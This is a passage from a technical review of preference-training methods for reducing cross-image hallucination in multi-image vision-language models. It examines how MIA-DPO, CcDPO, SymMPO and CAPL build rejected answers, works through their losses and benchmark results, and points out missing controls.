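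A correlation of 0.34 would help only a little in identifying wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and the attention ratios of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width. If the developer rejects the half with the lower ratios, about 64% of the rejected answers will be wrong, compared with 50% for a random selection. With the near-zero correlations that Mann and colleagues found, rejecting answers this way would be no better than chance.

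The share of rejected answers that are actually wrong also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose 40 out of 100 answers are wrong, and the rule rejects 80% of the wrong answers but also half of the right ones. It then rejects 32 wrong answers and 30 right ones. If only 20 answers are wrong, it rejects 16 wrong answers and 40 right ones. The rule therefore becomes less reliable as models improve, unless the threshold gets stricter.

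Because MIA-DPO has a correct answer for every question, developers don't need to rely on attention alone. For short answers such as colours and numbers, software can compare the model's answer with the dataset's and discard the pair if they match. For longer answers, another language model can do the comparison. Attention could then help select the wrong answers in which the model probably used another image. This would take more computation than MIA-DPO but would remove most of the correct answers from the rejected side.

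Agreement between repeated answers is another possible signal. Mann and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share that gave the most common one. This share correlated with correctness at 0.43, and when all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. Checking for disagreement might miss many cross-image errors, though, because a model that consistently takes the colour from the wrong image will repeat the same wrong answer.

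A developer can check the attention rule before training, using a few hundred of the model's answers, each labeled right or wrong, and their attention ratios. Comparing the error rate among answers below the threshold with the error rate among all the answers shows how much the rule adds for that model. Repeating the comparison for each image position and number of images would also show whether the thresholds work equally well across them.

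## Writing rejected answers by swapping and deleting image descriptions

Every MIA-DPO question names the image it is about, so a model can answer it while ignoring the other images. Li and colleagues object that such questions don't teach a model to keep track of all the images. If a user uploads four photographs and asks what they show, the question has no phrase such as "In Image1" to direct the model, and the answer has to cover all four.

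Their alternative is CcDPO (Context-to-Cue Direct Preference Optimization), which they released in May 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that year. It mainly trains the model to describe every image in order. The correct descriptions come from existing single-image datasets, and software makes the rejected answers by deleting, shortening or swapping these descriptions. This method doesn't need attention weights, and most of the pairs don't need answers from the model.

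Li and colleagues chose this task after testing LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model from 2024, on multi-image questions. Its accuracy was 7.37 points higher when the prompt included written captions of the images. Flawed, machine-written captions helped only about one point less than accurate ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the model answers badly because it is bad at describing several images. But captions also specify which image contains what, so the model may have seen each image well enough but lost track of which image the content came from.

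### What the captioning test measures

Context-AMBER-1K joins images from AMBER, a single-image hallucination benchmark, into sequences of four or eight. The model has to describe each image in turn, starting with "For Image 1". The main score, CHAIR, is the percentage of objects in a description that are not in the image. Li and colleagues calculate it for each image and average it over the sequence. A second score, coverage, measures how completely the model describes the sequence. The table gives both in per cent:

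| Model | CHAIR, 4 images | CHAIR, 8 images | Coverage, 4 images | Coverage, 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10.2 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 10.3 |
| with MIA-DPO | 8.9 | 28.2 | 83.9 | 36.7 |
| with CcDPO | 3.7 | 15.3 | 100.0 | 83.3 |

CHAIR rose from 10.2 to 50.6, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sharp increase in misread details, but missing descriptions also raise this score. When an answer stops early, the scoring procedure fills the gap with a copy of the preceding description. If the model describes Image 7 as a kitchen and then stops, the procedure compares the kitchen description with Image 8 and counts almost every object in it as invented.

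Suppose a model describes only four of eight images. If those four descriptions each have a CHAIR score of 10 and the four copies each score 90, the average is 50. Omission could therefore explain nearly all of the rise, even if the model described each image it did cover as accurately as before.

The paper gives no formula for coverage. If it were the share of images described, a coverage of 10.3% would mean that the model describes less than one image per eight-image sequence on average. CHAIR would then be about 80 under the same assumptions. Coverage is more likely to be the share of sequences that the model describes in full.

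On that reading, most of CcDPO's improvement with four images could also come from fewer omissions. If the untrained model left out one description in 26% of the sequences, 6.5% of the scored descriptions would be copies. If those copies had a CHAIR score of 90, the descriptions the model wrote would average about 4.7, compared with 3.7 after CcDPO. A clearer test would calculate CHAIR only for descriptions the model wrote and report the missing ones separately.

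Neither score isolates confusion between images. Describing the wrong image raises CHAIR, but so does mentioning an object that appears in none of the images. Li and colleagues report that confusion was common among the failures they examined, but they did not count the cases. A tester could remove the copies, check whether each invented object appears in another image of the sequence, and correct for chance matches.

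The table also weakens the objection to MIA-DPO. Training on questions about single images raised coverage of eight images from 10.3% to 36.7%, so it helps a model keep track of the other images, although training on complete descriptions helped much more.

### Complete and damaged descriptions

Li and colleagues call the first kind of training data context-level pairs. Each has two to five images and a general question such as "What is this photo about?" The chosen answer joins one detailed description per image. The rejected answer contains one of three changes. These examples are condensed from pairs that Li and colleagues published, and the second shows only two of its four images:

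| Change | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Error it penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | For Image 1: Two horses pull a carriage. For Image 2: A man serves at tennis. For Image 3: Surfers carry their boards. For Image 4: Umbrellas line a crowded beach. | For Image 1: Two horses pull a carriage. For Image 4: Umbrellas line a crowded beach. | Context omission |
| Shortening | For Image 2: A woman waits by a kerb with a suitcase and a handbag, near some cars and a bench. For Image 3: A man in a shop puts a hot dog in a bun, with many other hot dogs around him. | For Image 2: A woman stands by her luggage. For Image 3: A man picks a hot dog. | Omission of details within an image |
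| Swapping | For Image 1: A bathroom has a stained-glass window. For Image 2: A living room has antique furniture. For Image 3: People fly kites in a park. | For Image 1: A bathroom has a stained-glass window. For Image 2: People fly kites in a park. For Image 3: A living room has antique furniture. | Sequence confusion |

The three changes differ in how much the model needs the images to tell the chosen and rejected answers apart. In the deletion pair, the rejected answer jumps from Image 1 to Image 4. A model can learn to avoid this by continuing the numbering through the last image, without using the content of any image.

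The answers in the shortening pair differ only in length. The rejected short answer contains no mistake, so the pair penalises brevity. If the long description includes an object that isn't in the image, training makes the model more likely to mention that object.

Both answers in a swapping pair contain the same descriptions and match in style and length, so only the images show which description belongs to which image. This makes swapping the most direct way to teach a model to attribute content to the right image.

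Chosen answers in the context-level data average 285 tokens, and rejected answers average 165. A model could therefore reduce its loss partly by writing longer answers. Longer answers suit a captioning test that penalises missing descriptions, but a user with a short question may not want them.

### Descriptions of the wrong region

The second kind of data, needle-level pairs, targets misread details. In most of these pairs, software draws a green rectangle or a red circle on each image and adds the label "REF". The question asks for a description of the marked areas, and the rejected answer describes a different area of each image. In one pair, the mark is on a round vase at the far right, but the rejected answer describes a blue vase in the centre.

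Every description stays with its own image, so these pairs can't directly penalise cross-image confusion. They are closer to the single-image errors that Xu and colleagues measured, in which a model gives one car the colour of another. The chosen and rejected answers average 173 and 174 tokens, so length doesn't distinguish them. The automatic procedure does make mistakes. In one published pair, both answers describe the zebra in Image 3 in the same words, so the model learns almost nothing about the marked area from that part of the pair.

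### Changing the image instead of the answer

A smaller set of needle-level pairs keeps the answer fixed and changes the images. For example, one published answer places an elderly man to the right of some Chinese characters, and a contradicting image could show him on the left. The model should assign the answer a high probability with the matching image and a low probability with the contradicting one.

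Let Δ(*y* | *v*) be the log-ratio of answer *y* when the model receives the images *v* and the question, and Δ(*y* | ∅) its log-ratio when the model receives only the question. With $v_w$ for the matching images and $v_l$ for the contradicting ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y \mid v_w) - \Delta(y \mid \varnothing)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y \mid \varnothing) - \Delta(y \mid v_l)]\big)$$

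The first term falls when the matching images raise the answer's log-ratio above its value without images. The second falls when the contradicting images lower it below that value. At the start of training all the log-ratios are 0, so the loss is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. If the log-ratio reaches +2 with the matching images, 0 without images and −3 with the contradicting ones, and β is 0.1, the loss is about 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15.

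Since the answer is the same throughout, the model can reduce this loss only by making the answer's probability depend on the images, not by learning to prefer long answers or a certain style.

### Why the normalising term no longer cancels

The derivation of this loss has a gap. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) identifies it in earlier single-image methods that compare the same answer under two images, and the argument also applies to CcDPO.

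The rescaling factor *Z* drops out of the ordinary DPO loss only because both answers share one input. For one answer *y* to a question *x* under two sets of images, the difference in reward is

$$r(v_w,x,y) - r(v_l,x,y) = \underbrace{\beta\,[\Delta(y \mid v_w) - \Delta(y \mid v_l)]}_{u} + \underbrace{\beta \log Z(v_w,x) - \beta \log Z(v_l,x)}_{c}$$

Here the two values of *Z* belong to different inputs, so *c* is generally not 0. Methods that use only *u* omit *c*. The same happens when one of the inputs has no images, as in CcDPO.

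Liu and colleagues show that omitting *c* changes how strongly a pair affects the model, but not the direction of the update. The pair's weight in the update is σ(−(*u* + *c*)) with *c* and σ(−*u*) without it. If *u* is 0.5, the weight without *c* is 0.38, but it should be 0.18 if *c* is 1 and 0.62 if *c* is −1.

Calculating *c* is impractical because *Z* is a sum over all possible answers. Ordinary preference pairs don't determine *c* either, because adding the same reward to every answer to one input would change *c* but not people's preferences among those answers. Setting *c* to 0 is therefore an assumption about how rewards compare between images. The objection is mathematically sound, but only experiments can show whether the assumption is harmful.

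### The symmetric alternative

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in SymMPO (Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization), released in June 2025. They find a similar second image *v*′ and give it its own correct answer *y*′. The main new part of the loss consists of two ordinary comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y \mid v) - \Delta(y' \mid v)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y' \mid v') - \Delta(y \mid v')]\big)$$

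Each comparison uses one input, so *Z* cancels. Each answer is chosen once and rejected once. If the model learned to prefer the wording of *y* regardless of the image, the first term would fall but the second would rise by at least as much.

The full loss adds an ordinary DPO term, a term that keeps the two gaps similar in size, and an anchor term that discourages the correct answers from becoming less probable, which is also the purpose of the NLL term. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 21,400 image-question pairs with SymMPO, ordinary DPO and mDPO, an earlier method that compares one answer under two images. The table gives results in per cent:

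| Training | AMBER accuracy | MMStar score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object-HalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 33.3 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 71.3 | 33.4 | 49.0 | 12.9 |
| mDPO | 80.6 | 34.2 | 50.0 | 19.9 |
| SymMPO | 82.6 | 34.8 | 42.7 | 19.5 |

SymMPO did better than mDPO on all four, mostly by small margins. The largest difference is on MMHal-Bench, which has only 96 images, so the gap amounts to seven answers. Ordinary DPO was best on Object-HalBench, which checks detailed descriptions for invented objects. Liu and colleagues blame their training data, because the captions it was built from tend to leave out fine detail.

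These results don't show that omitting *c* was the problem, because SymMPO also trains on correct answers for the second image. Removing the symmetric pair loss lowered AMBER accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the anchor term lowered it by 3.1. All the tests use single images.

One disadvantage of SymMPO is that it requires a correct answer to be produced for each second image. Swapping descriptions avoids this extra work. In the earlier example, the original answer is correct when the photographs are in the order bathroom, living room, kites. If the last two photographs change places, the swapped answer is correct instead. Each answer could therefore be the chosen one for one order and the rejected one for the other. Neither paper tests this combination.

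### The dataset and the main results

Li and colleagues named their dataset MultiScope-42k. It contains 41,800 pairs:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Images per input | Average tokens, chosen | Average tokens, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-level | 27,300 | 2 to 5 | 285 | 165 |
| Needle-level, marked regions | 10,800 | 2 to 4 | 173 | 174 |
| Needle-level, changed images | 3,700 | 2 to 4 | 66 | 66 |

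About 7,000 of the context-level pairs use multi-image questions from the training data for Mantis, the model by Jiang and colleagues, instead of edited descriptions. Their rejected answers come from a model that received the images with added noise. The final version of the paper discloses this, but in the first version Li and colleagues stated that training included no multi-image questions. Both versions report the same benchmark scores. Gains on question-answering benchmarks may therefore come partly from training on similar questions.

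Training has three stages, one for each row of the table and in that order. β and the weight of the NLL term are both 0.1, as in MIA-DPO. Li and colleagues compared CcDPO with MIA-DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good answers without using rejected ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MuirBench is a set of 2,600 multi-image questions in 12 categories:

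| Model and training | MuirBench | Mantis-Eval | Average of seven multi-image benchmarks | Average of eight single-image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.5 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 | 64.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 |
| with MIA-DPO | 41.4 | 60.3 | 61.9 | 69.0 |
| with CcDPO | 48.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 40.5 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 73.8 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 43.1 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
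| with MIA-DPO | 40.1 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| with CcDPO | 44.8 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 74.1 |

CcDPO raised the multi-image average by 4.6 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 2.7 for Qwen2-VL, without lowering the single-image average. Without Mantis-Eval, LLaVA-OneVision's average gain drops to about 3.7 points.

Li and colleagues' supervised run on MultiScope-42k produced 1.6 of the 4.6 points gained by LLaVA-OneVision and 0.6 of the 2.7 gained by Qwen2-VL. The remaining gain suggests that the models learned something from the rejected answers and changed images that they didn't learn from good answers alone. This is better evidence for preference training than the MIA-DPO experiments, which lacked this kind of control, although it rests on one reported score per setting.

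CcDPO also scored highest on much longer inputs. MM-NIAH tests whether a model can find an image hidden in a long document, with inputs containing from a few images to over a hundred. LLaVA-OneVision averaged 71.7% before training, 78.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 81.1% with MIA-DPO and 84.5% with CcDPO. MIA-DPO's gain was about three quarters of CcDPO's, so it doesn't do poorly on every task with many images, as it did on MuirBench.

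### How fair the comparison with MIA-DPO is

MultiScope-42k is larger than the MIA-DPO dataset, so Li and colleagues also trained LLaVA-OneVision on a subset of 28,100 pairs. This model's multi-image average was 66.5%, compared with 61.9% for the model trained on MIA-DPO's 28,900 pairs. Dataset size therefore explains little of the difference.

The amount of text still differed, since most MIA-DPO answers have fewer than 30 tokens, while the chosen answers in the subset average roughly 210. CcDPO's model also trained on some of the Mantis questions, which aren't part of MIA-DPO.

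The origin of the MIA-DPO pairs matters more, because each model is supposed to train on its own rejected answers. Li and colleagues don't say they built a new dataset for LLaVA-OneVision, and the dataset that the MIA-DPO researchers made for LLaVA-1.5 also has exactly 28,900 pairs. If Li and colleagues reused those pairs, they trained LLaVA-OneVision to avoid the mistakes of an older, weaker model. A fair test would use new MIA-DPO pairs generated for each model.

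### What the ablations leave open

Li and colleagues didn't test deletion, shortening and swapping separately, so nobody can tell from their results which change helped. They compared only the larger stages. The table shows how many percentage points LLaVA-OneVision gained over its accuracy before training:

| Training | Mantis-Eval | MuirBench | BLINK | Q-Bench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-level only | 8.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
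| Needle-level only | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Needle-level, then context-level | 5.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Context-level, then needle-level | 9.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Training on each level alone helped. Context-level training produced almost the whole gain on Mantis-Eval, as expected if its Mantis questions had an effect. But needle-level training, which contains none of those questions, also raised the score by 4.6 points.

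The scores by category raise doubts about how the method works. Li and colleagues credit context-level training with gains on MuirBench tasks that require an overview of all the images, including 16.4 points for finding similar images and 9.8 for matching images with text. But in their results, similarity accuracy fell from 33.1% to 30.3% after context-level training, then rose to 48.0% after training on marked regions. Most of the gain in image-text matching also came at that later stage. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy at putting images in order fell from 20.3% to 13.0% over the three stages, although Qwen2-VL's rose from 9.3% to 18.8%.

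A developer could separate the effects of the three changes by training one model on each, with the same images, chosen answers and number of pairs. Deletion should mainly improve coverage, and shortening should mainly make the descriptions longer. If swapping teaches attribution, the model trained on it should have the lowest confusion rate when the question names a target image. The developer would need to measure omissions, description length and confusion separately, because an average benchmark score would hide these differences.

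### Whether edited descriptions resemble real errors

A model asked to describe a living room would rarely give a detailed description of people flying kites in a park, even if the next image shows that scene. In the errors described earlier, the model often moves one detail between images, such as the colour of a motorcycle, and gets the rest right. A swapped description therefore resembles sequence confusion much more than element interference.

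The deletions may also differ from the omissions models actually make. The published example removes the descriptions of Images 2 and 3 and keeps the one for Image 4. Li and colleagues explain how they score omissions with an example of an answer that stops before the last image. If models usually fail this way, the rejected answers should stop early too.

A model gains little directly from learning to avoid an answer it would almost never write. Training can still help if the model learns something more general from the pair, such as using the image number to find the right image. CcDPO's results suggest some generalisation, since coverage rose to 83.3% on sequences of eight images even though its training inputs had at most five.

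Single-image experiments don't settle whether a model's own mistakes make better rejected answers, because the methods compared differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, POVID, which inserts errors into correct answers, reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object-HalBench from 56.5% to 35.9%. OPA-DPO, which corrects mistakes in answers that a model produced, reduced it to 6.1% with fewer pairs. HA-DPO also corrects such answers, but only reduced the rate to 44.9%.

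Smaller edits could make the rejected answers more like element interference. If Image 2 shows a white car and Image 3 a red motorcycle, software could swap the two colours and change nothing else. The chosen and rejected answers would then have the same length and style, and the model would need the images to tell them apart. The software would have to check that neither image contains a second car or motorcycle that makes the edited description true.

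Before choosing the edits, a developer can have the model describe a few hundred image sequences and count how often it stops early, skips an image, describes the wrong one or moves a single detail to the wrong image. The developer can then include more of the most frequent errors in the dataset. The developer can also compare the average log-probability per token of the edited answers with that of the model's own wrong answers. If the edited answers are far less probable, the model's own errors are likely to be more useful training data.

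## Producing rejected answers by blocking attention between images

A developer can make the model write a worse answer itself by restricting its attention, instead of editing descriptions. Yang and colleagues do this in CAPL (Cross-Image Attention calibration and Preference Learning), released in March 2026. The model answers each question twice. The first time, it has more attention between the images than usual. Another model corrects this answer, and the corrected answer becomes the chosen one. The second time, the model has no attention between the images, and its answer becomes the rejected one.

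The method is meant for questions that require comparing images, such as what has changed between two photographs of a kitchen. Yang and colleagues object that MIA-DPO and CcDPO often combine unrelated images, so the model doesn't have to work out how one image relates to another.

### The diagnosis

Yang and colleagues blame errors in comparisons on the causal mask, which lets information flow only from earlier images to later ones. They argue that this prevents the model from linking the images properly, so it answers with what the text makes likely. For example, if asked what has changed between two images of a kitchen, it might name something that often changes in kitchens.

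The mask may cause these errors even though the question's tokens can attend to both images and could compare them, because there is evidence that image tokens do part of the comparison. *Kamera* (Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) studied software that processes pages or video segments separately and stores the results for reuse, so a stored page's tokens contain nothing from the page before it. On questions about two-page documents, accuracy stayed at 57% when the answer was on one page. When a question required both pages, accuracy fell from 41% to 28% in one type of model and from 28% to 15% in another. A mask that stopped the later page from attending to the earlier one reproduced the loss of information. Processing pages separately can also hurt tasks that don't require a comparison. In a different test, accuracy at finding a single image in a long document fell from 74% to 38%.

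These results show that removing attention between images does harm, but there is weaker evidence that letting earlier images attend to later ones helps. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, let image tokens attend to later image tokens without retraining the model. Scores rose from 16.2 to 16.7 on describing changes between two images and from 16.6 to 18.1 on describing how two images are related. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) also argues that the causal mask restricts image tokens unnecessarily. Both papers also let tokens attend to later tokens within the same image, so any benefit may not come from attention between images.

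Park and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that attention between images mixes content that should stay separate. Their method, FOCUS, runs the model once for each image with noise over the others, then combines the output scores. Without training, it raised accuracy by up to 5.5 points on Mantis-Eval and 3.2 on MuirBench. They agree that processing images entirely separately would lose the relationships between them.

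Both diagnoses could be right for different questions. Attention between images may help a model compare two kitchens but also make it more likely to say that a car in one photograph has the colour of a motorcycle in another. If so, CAPL might improve comparisons while increasing cross-image confusion, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure.

### The two masks

For two images followed by a question, the masks work like this:

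| Attention | Normal mask | Open mask (chosen answers) | Blocked mask (rejected answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Image 1 to Image 2 | no | yes, between selected tokens | no |
| From Image 2 to Image 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Within each image | up to the current token | up to the current token | up to the current token |
| From the question to both images | yes | yes | yes |

The blocked mask is the same as the isolated attention that Tian and colleagues tested, and the open mask resembles their SoFt Attention.

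To select tokens for the open mask, CAPL ranks the tokens of each image by the length of their vectors:

$$s_{k,i} = \|\mathbf{h}_{k,i}\|_2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{k,i}$ is the vector of token *i* in image *k*, and its length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The open mask applies to the fraction ρ of tokens with the longest vectors. Yang and colleagues set ρ to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 and to 0.9 for GLM-4.1V.

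This excludes few tokens. For an image with 576 tokens, 547 would qualify at ρ = 0.95 and 518 at ρ = 0.9. A link between two images opens only if both of its tokens qualify, so about 90% of the possible links open at 0.95 and about 81% at 0.9. Scores rose with ρ but dipped slightly as it approached 1, which Yang and colleagues attribute to noise in a few tokens.

Vector length also doesn't depend on the question, so it can't identify the tokens that matter for a particular comparison. If a developer measures it in the language model's middle layers, the rule will tend to keep the visual attention sinks that Kang and colleagues identified, because the sinks' vectors contain extremely large values.

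### How much of the one-way bias remains

The models learned with causal attention, so Yang and colleagues limit the change in two ways. They average the attention weights under the two masks:

$$\mathbf{A}^{\text{fuse}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{A}^{\text{causal}} + \mathbf{A}^{\text{open}}\right)$$

They also apply the open mask only in odd-numbered layers and keep the normal mask in the others.

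Suppose each image has one token and all the scores are equal. With the normal mask, Image 1's token gives itself a weight of 1 and Image 2 a weight of 0. With the open mask, both weights are 0.5, so the averages over the two masks are 0.75 and 0.25. Image 2's token gives Image 1 a weight of 0.5 under both masks, so the average is also 0.5. In the next layer, the weight from Image 1 to Image 2 returns to 0, so it averages 0.125 over the two layers, compared with 0.5 in the other direction.

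The open mask therefore reduces the imbalance between earlier and later images but does not remove it. CAPL also keeps the normal position encodings. When Cheng and colleagues reordered answer options, they found that position encodings mattered as much as the mask.

The trained model uses the open mask too, so the software has to calculate two sets of attention weights in half the layers. Adding an image to a conversation also changes the vectors of the images before it, which means the software can't simply reuse the results it stored for them.

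### How CAPL builds and uses the pairs

For each question, the procedure is:

1. The model answers with the open mask.
2. Qwen3, a more advanced model, corrects the answer. The result is the chosen answer.
3. The model answers the same question with the blocked mask. The result is the rejected answer.
4. The model trains on the pair with the DPO loss and the NLL term.

The model uses the blocked mask only to generate the rejected answer. In training, both answers have the same input, so the standard DPO loss applies.

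Qwen3's corrections make the results harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues don't say whether it could see the images or the correct answers from the datasets, or how often it changed an answer. Its corrections may also leave traces of its style in the chosen answers, while the rejected answers come from the model alone. As in MIA-DPO, training could reward this difference in style.

The 3,600 samples come from four sources: WikiArt, a collection of artworks; MDVP, which contains images with marked regions; Mantis-Instruct, the training data of Jiang and colleagues; and VLM2-Bench. *VLM2-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of more than 3,000 questions about matching details across images, such as recognising the same person in several photographs. Developers who train a model on these questions can't use them to test it afterwards. Yang and colleagues report that none of the training data overlaps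 with their test benchmarks.

They train with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model and trains only those. The NLL weight is 2.5 for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 and 2 for GLM-4.1V. They don't report β. If it is 0.1, as in MIA-DPO and CcDPO, then at a weight of 2.5 the NLL term supplies about 98% of the initial push towards the chosen answer, because their formula sums the loss over all the answer's tokens. If the training code instead divides the NLL term by the answer's length, its share would be a third for a 100-token answer. In either case, imitation of the corrected answers could account for a large part of the gains.

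### What kind of mistake the blocked mask provokes

All three models answered less accurately under the blocked mask than they ordinarily did, by about 20% for GLM-4.1V. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept some rejected answers that still reached the right conclusion. They argue that the reasoning in these answers must be faulty because the model couldn't link the images.

A model may still give a correct answer for good reasons when attention between images is blocked, because the question's tokens and the answer's tokens can attend to every image. Text can also carry information between the images. If the label "Image 2" comes after the first image, its tokens can take in information from that image, and the second image's tokens can then attend to the label. A developer who wants a complete block has to prevent this too, for example by putting all the text after the images.

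Blocking attention between images can even improve answers, as it did for two models in Cheng and colleagues' book comparisons when combined with shared positions. A developer should therefore check that blocking lowers accuracy on the training questions before using the resulting answers as rejected ones. Where the correct answer is known, removing rejected answers that match it would be safer than assuming their reasoning is wrong.

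The mask also seems poorly suited to producing cross-image confusion, because it blocks one route by which details can move between images. It probably adds more missed relationships than misplaced details, so CAPL's pairs should be more useful for teaching a model to compare images than for teaching it which image a detail came from. Counting each type of error in the rejected answers would test this.

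### Results on three models

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after CAPL, with one reported score per setting. The three models are open models from 2024 and 2025 with seven to nine billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 54.60 → 57.76 | 54.81 → 55.76 | 58.17 → 61.33 |
| MuirBench | 58.42 → 62.00 | 48.54 → 52.12 | 57.84 → 60.57 |
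| NLVR2 | 79.85 → 80.05 | 90.42 → 90.13 | 84.98 → 84.87 |
| Q-Bench2 | 71.1 → 72.4 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 74.4 → 73.6 |
| MIBench | 72.42 → 71.06 | 63.42 → 65.11 | 70.86 → 71.70 |
| MIRB | 52.73 → 56.55 | 54.18 → 56.55 | 59.96 → 60.06 |

All three models improved on BLINK, MuirBench and MIRB, but their scores hardly changed on NLVR2, which uses pairs of photographs. If CAPL made models better at comparing images in general, their NLVR2 scores should have risen too. InternVL2.5 may have had little room to improve because it scored high before training, but Qwen2.5-VL started at about 80% and had more room.

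MIBench's 5,000 questions also test comparison, along with subtle differences, temporal and logical reasoning, and references to visual content, according to *Visual Tokens on Demand* (2026). Qwen2.5-VL's score on MIBench fell by 1.36 points, while the other two models' scores rose by 1.69 and 0.84.

BLINK and MuirBench cover more than multi-image hallucination, although Yang and colleagues present them as tests of it. *BLINK* tests visual perception, including relative depth and signs of image forgery, and about two fifths of its 3,807 questions contain only one image. In *MuirBench*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined 100 of GPT-4o's errors on the benchmark. The most common problem was a missed detail, which occurred in 26 cases. In 14 cases, the model failed to recognise the same object in different scenes.

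MuirBench also pairs every question with a similar one that has no correct answer, and the model should say so instead of picking a plausible option. A model could raise its score by recognising more of these unanswerable questions without getting better at comparing images. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question would show whether this happened with CAPL.

Single-image scores changed little overall. Accuracy on POPE, which tests for hallucinated objects, rose by 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.1 for InternVL2.5 and 1.4 for GLM-4.1V. On AMBER, GLM-4.1V lost 0.7 points while the other two gained slightly. With only one image, the open mask is identical to the normal one, so the POPE gains must come from the training. This suggests that training on the corrected answers also improved how the models describe images in general.

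### Where the gain on MuirBench comes from

Yang and colleagues tested four versions of GLM-4.1V on MuirBench. In one of them, the rejected answers came from the model without the block. Multiplying the scores for each task by the number of questions that Wang and colleagues list gives the number of correct answers:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers out of 2,600 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
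| Base model | 57.9 | 1,504 | – |
| Open mask without training | 58.1 | 1,510 | 6 |
| Training with ordinary rejected answers | 59.5 | 1,546 | 36 |
| Training with blocked-attention rejected answers | 60.6 | 1,575 | 29 |

The full method answered 71 more questions correctly. The open mask alone accounts for about 8% of this gain, training with ordinary rejected answers for 51%, and switching to blocked-attention answers for 41%. For the other two models, the open mask alone produced about 15% of the gain on MuirBench. This agrees with the small gains that Pei and colleagues found without training.

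The 29 additional correct answers from blocking are the most direct evidence that the new rejected answers help, but the gain could be partly chance. If exactly one of the two trained versions were right on each of 300 questions, a gap of at least 29 would occur by chance about one time in ten. Results could also vary between training runs of the same version.

The largest part of this gain, 11 answers, comes from visual retrieval, in which the model looks for photographs of the same building. The base model got 174 of 292 questions right. Training with ordinary rejected answers lowered this to 163, while training with blocked-attention answers left it at 174, so the new rejected answers avoided a loss on this task but did not improve on the base model. They did worse than ordinary ones on attribute similarity, with 117 correct answers instead of 123, and on matching images with text, with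 337 instead of 340.

Yang and colleagues highlight a 7.0-point gain over the base model on geographic questions. There are only 100 of these questions, so the gain is seven more correct answers, four of them due to blocking attention between images.

### Missing controls

The experiments can't separate the effect of the rejected answers from that of the rest of the training. Between the second and third versions in the table, the model learned from answers that Qwen3 had corrected, was penalized for its own worse answers, and had a chance to adapt to the open mask. Any of these could have produced most of the 36 additional correct answers.

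Training on the corrected answers alone, with the same questions and open mask, would show how much the rejected answers add. Yang and colleagues argue that such training can't suppress a model's own errors, but they report no run that tests this, whereas the CcDPO experiments included one. Another useful control would be training on CAPL's pairs with the normal mask. If this worked equally well, developers could avoid the extra overhead of the open mask.

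The paper also claims that the open mask reduces position bias, but it reports no test with the images in a different order. The mask still favours one direction, and the training could introduce new preferences for certain positions.

MuirBench's ordering task can't replace a shuffling test because it measures whether the model can arrange images to match a description, not whether its answers stay the same when the input order changes. It has only 64 questions. The four versions scored 20.3%, 23.4%, 20.3% and 21.9% (13, 15, 13 and 14 correct answers), so the reported improvement of 1.6 points comes from a single question. Wang and colleagues put random guessing at 22.8% and human accuracy at 87.5%, so GLM-4.1V showed no sign that it could do the task before or after training.

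CAPL also lacks a comparison with MIA-DPO or CcDPO on the same model, and scores from separate papers are a poor substitute. Park and colleagues report 29.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MuirBench before any correction, about half the 58.4% that Yang and colleagues report for the same model. This gap must come mainly from differences in how they ran the test, and it is many times larger than CAPL's gain.

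## Training on reordered images

CAPL changes how images attend to one another. Developers can also leave the attention unchanged and train the model on the same images in several orders, correcting the label for each order. Better prompts probably can't replace this training. Paruchuri and colleagues found that the prompt changes they tested on Gemini models didn't carry over from text to visual reasoning, and they recommend work on training and architecture instead.

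### Keeping the labels correct

"How many dogs do these photographs show in total?" has the same answer in every order, so software can shuffle the images and keep the label. A question that names an image needs more care. Suppose image A shows a red car, B a white car and C a blue car, and the software reorders A, B, C to C, A, B. There are two correct ways to adapt a question about Image 2:

| Order | Question | Correct answer |
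|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | What colour is the car in Image 2? | White |
| C, A, B, with the question updated | What colour is the car in Image 3? | White |
| C, A, B, with the question unchanged | What colour is the car in Image 2? | Red |

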